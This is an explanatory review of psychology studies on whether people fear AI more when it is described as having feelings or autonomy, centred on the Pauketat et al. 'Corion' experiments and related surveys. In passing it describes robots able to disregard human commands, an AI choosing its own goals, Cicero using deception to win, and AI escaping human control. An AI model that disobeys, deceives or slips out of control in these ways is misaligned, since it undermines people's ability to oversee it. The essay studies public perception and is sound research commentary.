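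In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same virtual-reality scene of a man and a woman chatting in a plaza, and varied only what each group was told about it. According to the science news site ZME Science, the characters complained about the heat, the woman was annoyed at a friend for being late, and the man sympathised. Stein and Ohler told each group that either humans or computers controlled the characters, and that the conversation was either scripted or spontaneous. People found the scene eeriest when they believed that computers were producing the emotional conversation by themselves.

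This result doesn't isolate the effect of feeling, because the eeriest version combined emotional skill with autonomy. If a computer recites a script, people can attribute its sympathy to the scriptwriter. Stein and Ohler connect the eeriness with a threat to human distinctiveness, since people think empathy sets humans apart.

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) found that autonomy could be threatening too. They showed people in the US a video of robots performing tasks. Some heard that the robots could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only obey. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources, safety and human identity, and was more opposed to robotics research. The perceived threat to jobs, resources and safety often explained more of this opposition than the threat to identity did.

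Gray and Wegner found that machines seemed creepy when they appeared to have feelings, but not when they appeared to have agency, while Złotowski and colleagues found that a kind of agency was threatening. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "agency". Gray and Wegner used it for a supercomputer that planned ahead and controlled itself, which sounds clever and well behaved, whereas Złotowski and colleagues studied robots that could ignore orders. The studies also measured different reactions. A machine can be creepy without being threatening, or the reverse, so a computer that feels hungry may unsettle people without threatening anyone's job.

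An AI's intelligence may sometimes be enough to make people uneasy. Pauketat and colleagues cite a later experiment by Stein and colleagues in which a complex AI seemed eerie with or without a human body, while a simple algorithm seemed eerie only when it had a human body.

### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues ran the best test of whether feelings or self-direction makes AI seem threatening, in four experiments with 2,702 US adults recruited through Prolific. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that, like a chatbot, does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

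In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and act independently. When a cool breeze blew in, it stopped doing maths to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, Corion had moods and emotions, and felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked these capacities. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the last two varied both, so some participants read about an AI that was sentient but not autonomous.

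Everyone then answered the three AIMS questions about harm from robots and AIs. The table gives the effects as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
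|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | about 0.24 | no significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | about 0.11 | no significant effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm slightly in all three experiments. The average effect, giving more weight to the larger experiments, was about 0.17. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a randomly chosen person who had read about the other Corion about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if autonomy had no effect.

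The effect is small even though the descriptions were very persuasive. In the first experiment, people rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 if they had read that it was autonomous and 12 if they had read that it wasn't. Reading that it was autonomous raised perceived harm by only about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7.

The experiments may understate how frightening self-direction can be. People read about one AI, Corion, but answered questions about AI in general, so they could have found Corion alarming without changing their minds about other AIs. Corion's own goals were also harmless and gave little sign that it was seeking power. For example, it abandoned its work to read about the weather.

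### Why sentience raised fear only once

In the second experiment, people who read about a sentient Corion saw AI as more harmful, but this effect disappeared in the next two. Pauketat and colleagues first considered two explanations. One was that the news about AI had changed, because the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release. The other was that the third experiment labelled autonomy and sentience as separate things, which may have confused people who think of them as one. Sentience still made no significant difference in the fourth experiment, which dropped the labels, so the labels probably weren't the reason.

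A better explanation is that people in the second experiment assumed that an AI with feelings would also act on its own. Nobody had told them whether Corion was autonomous, yet those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it wasn't. In the later experiments, people knew whether Corion was autonomous, so they had much less reason to infer this from its feelings. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment also suggested that sentience can raise perceived harm by making an AI seem more autonomous.

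If this is right, telling people that a chatbot has feelings may frighten some of them because they conclude that it also has a will of its own. But that can't explain the supercomputer experiment, in which people were much more uneasy about the computer that could feel, even though they gave it the same average agency rating as the ordinary one (1.83).

Every participant read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped, but this story may have meant different things to the two groups. Mistreating an AI with feelings might arouse sympathy, which could cancel out some of the fear, or it might suggest that the AI has a grudge.

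The sentient Corion did change other attitudes. Across all the outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion and how much moral consideration they gave AI, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 versus 0.70). This was not true of perceived harm. Describing Corion as autonomous made people slightly more worried about AI and also more inclined to give it moral consideration.

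Seeing more harm in AI didn't consistently lead people to support more bans on advanced AI. Autonomy had no significant effect on this support in any experiment, while sentience raised it in the second, lowered it in the third and left it unchanged in the fourth. Perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of about 0.5, so an effect of 0.17 on perceived harm would suggest an effect of only about 0.09 (0.5 × 0.17) on support for bans. Most of these experiments were too small to detect an effect of that size.

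### Thinking and feeling together

*The fearful mind of artificial intelligence* (Kitchens and Meier, 2025) comes closer to addressing fear of catastrophe. It examined how fear and "perceived existential threat" relate to an AI's cognitive and emotional capabilities. According to Pauketat and colleagues, the main finding is that an AI with both kinds of capability is scarier than an AI with only one.

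This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Feelings and intelligence may each be more alarming when a machine has both, because it could then be angry and clever enough to act on its anger. But the Corion experiments offer little support for this combined effect. In the third experiment, people who read that Corion was both autonomous and sentient saw more harm in AI than those who read that it was only sentient or neither, but not significantly more than those who read that it was only autonomous. The larger fourth experiment found no significant differences between any of these groups. Cognitive ability isn't the same as autonomy, though, so both sets of results could be right.

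"Existential threat" doesn't always mean extinction, either. *Suspicious of AI?*, a 2025 study of perceived AI autonomy and conspiracy beliefs, adapted its questions from an "Existential Threat Scale". In one item, people rated how true it was that AI often made them afraid for themselves. Someone who expects to lose their job or be scammed could agree with that.

The Sentience Institute says a supplement to its AIMS survey covered reactions to AI mental faculties. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) confirms that the institute ran a supplement alongside the 2025 wave. Neither account gives the supplement's results, which could be valuable because AIMS uses a more representative sample than the Corion experiments did.

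### How much mind people see in real AI systems

Corion is imaginary, so it matters how the descriptions compare with what people think of real AI. Ladak and colleagues had 975 US adults rate the agency and experience of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each person saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them from 0 to 100.

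Average ratings of the AIs' agency ran from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Ratings for experience ran from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, which still scored far below an ant. People rated the sentient Corion 69 for sentience. The questions differed, but the experiments evidently tested reactions to a machine with much more feeling than people see in existing machines.

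The gap is smaller for self-direction. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, people rated LLMs at about 42 on average for deciding their own goals, roughly halfway between the two versions of Corion. Someone who moved from that average to a firm belief that ChatGPT has its own goals would shift about half as far as the experiment moved people. If fear rises in proportion, the effect on fear would be about half as large.

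Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome, but they didn't measure fear. They averaged the two answers into a score for *moral agency*, the capacity to do right or wrong. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest of the AIs, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. Cicero scored relatively low, although it was rated highest for planning and self-control and its description said it could use deception to win.

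Across the AIs, people held machines more responsible when they saw more agency or more experience in them. But the results for the car and Cicero suggest that the setting also matters, since a car's mistake can kill someone, unlike a lie in a board game. Fear may likewise depend as much on what a machine is in a position to do as on how much of a mind people see in it. Adding one question about fear to this survey would test that.

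### Fear of AI judges, doctors and priests

People can also fear AI because it has too little mind. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) tested a specific theory about fear of AI, using a survey rather than an experiment. They asked 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

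Participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good worker in each job, such as a judge, should be. They then rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have each trait, and how afraid they were of AI in each job. The researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential met or exceeded what the job required, giving a score from 0 to 8. If someone thought a judge needed 90 for fairness and AI could reach 70, fairness would not add to the score.

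For each additional trait people thought AI could match, their fear was about one point lower on a 100-point scale. Someone who thought it could match all eight would be only about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it could match none. The score explained about 0.4% of the variation in individual answers. How much potential people saw in AI overall didn't predict fear by itself.

The theory fits averages much better. When Dong and colleagues compared average answers for each job in each country, the score explained 40% of the variation. Much of that comes from differences between jobs that were similar across countries. AI judges ranked first or second for fear in all 20 countries, and AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17. After the researchers allowed for these differences, the score explained 15%. The score also underestimated fear of AI judges, and the expected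 pattern didn't appear in China, Japan or Turkey, the three least fearful countries.

In this study, people who thought AI could have the right human traits were a little less afraid. The experiments tested different traits, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. Most of the eight traits in this study are qualities people want in a colleague, and none is about feeling pain or wanting power. "Determined" is the closest to self-direction, and it is normally a compliment. The negative correlation between attributed mind and fear in the 2023 AIMS supplement may have a similar cause, because most of its items also described good qualities.

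Weak evidence suggests that human traits in AI can also frighten people. Among people who set the same requirements for a job and saw the same number of them matched, those who saw more potential in AI were slightly more afraid. People may be reassured by an AI that just meets the requirements but see one that far exceeds them as a rival. However, the three measures overlap so heavily that a different way of counting could easily change this result.

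### How far the results apply to fear of catastrophe

| Study | What went with a stronger reaction | Reaction measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Wegner | A machine that feels | Unease |
| Stein and Ohler | A computer producing emotional talk by itself | Eeriness |
| Złotowski and colleagues | Robots that can disobey | Threat to jobs, resources, safety and human identity |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Autonomy, and sentience in one experiment | Harm to oneself, people in the USA and future generations |
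| Kitchens and Meier | Thinking and feeling together | Fear and perceived existential threat |
| Dong and colleagues | Lack of the traits a job needs | Fear of AI in that job |

Only Kitchens and Meier set out to measure whether people see AI as an existential threat. None of the other studies measured whether people think AI will cause human extinction or escape human control.

Eeriness is the least useful guide to concern about catastrophic risk, because people can find a talking doll creepy without thinking it endangers humanity, and can fear an AI system that seems mundane. Eeriness also probably depends on novelty, since a computer that talks about its emotions was a stranger idea in 2012 than it is now.

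Fears about jobs and human uniqueness are also a poor substitute for fear of AI catastrophe. An AI that wrote better novels than people do would threaten both jobs and uniqueness, even if it always obeyed. The robot experiment is more relevant than its measure suggests, because a robot that disregards commands is a small-scale version of AI escaping control. But telling people that a robot can disobey comes close to telling them that it is dangerous, so it's no surprise that they see a threat.

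The harm questions in the Corion experiments are the best substitute. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, agreement with these statements correlated with agreement with the extinction statement at very roughly 0.65. If autonomy affects belief in extinction only through this general sense of threat, an effect of 0.17 on perceived harm would imply an effect of about 0.11 on belief in extinction (0.65 × 0.17), which is very small.

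The true effect could be larger, because self-direction has more to do with losing control of AI than with most other harms. Someone who reads that an AI chooses its own goals has a reason to doubt that people can control it, but learns nothing about scams or data centres. Pauketat and colleagues have put their materials online, so another team could repeat the Corion experiment with the AIMS statements about extinction and human control added at the end.
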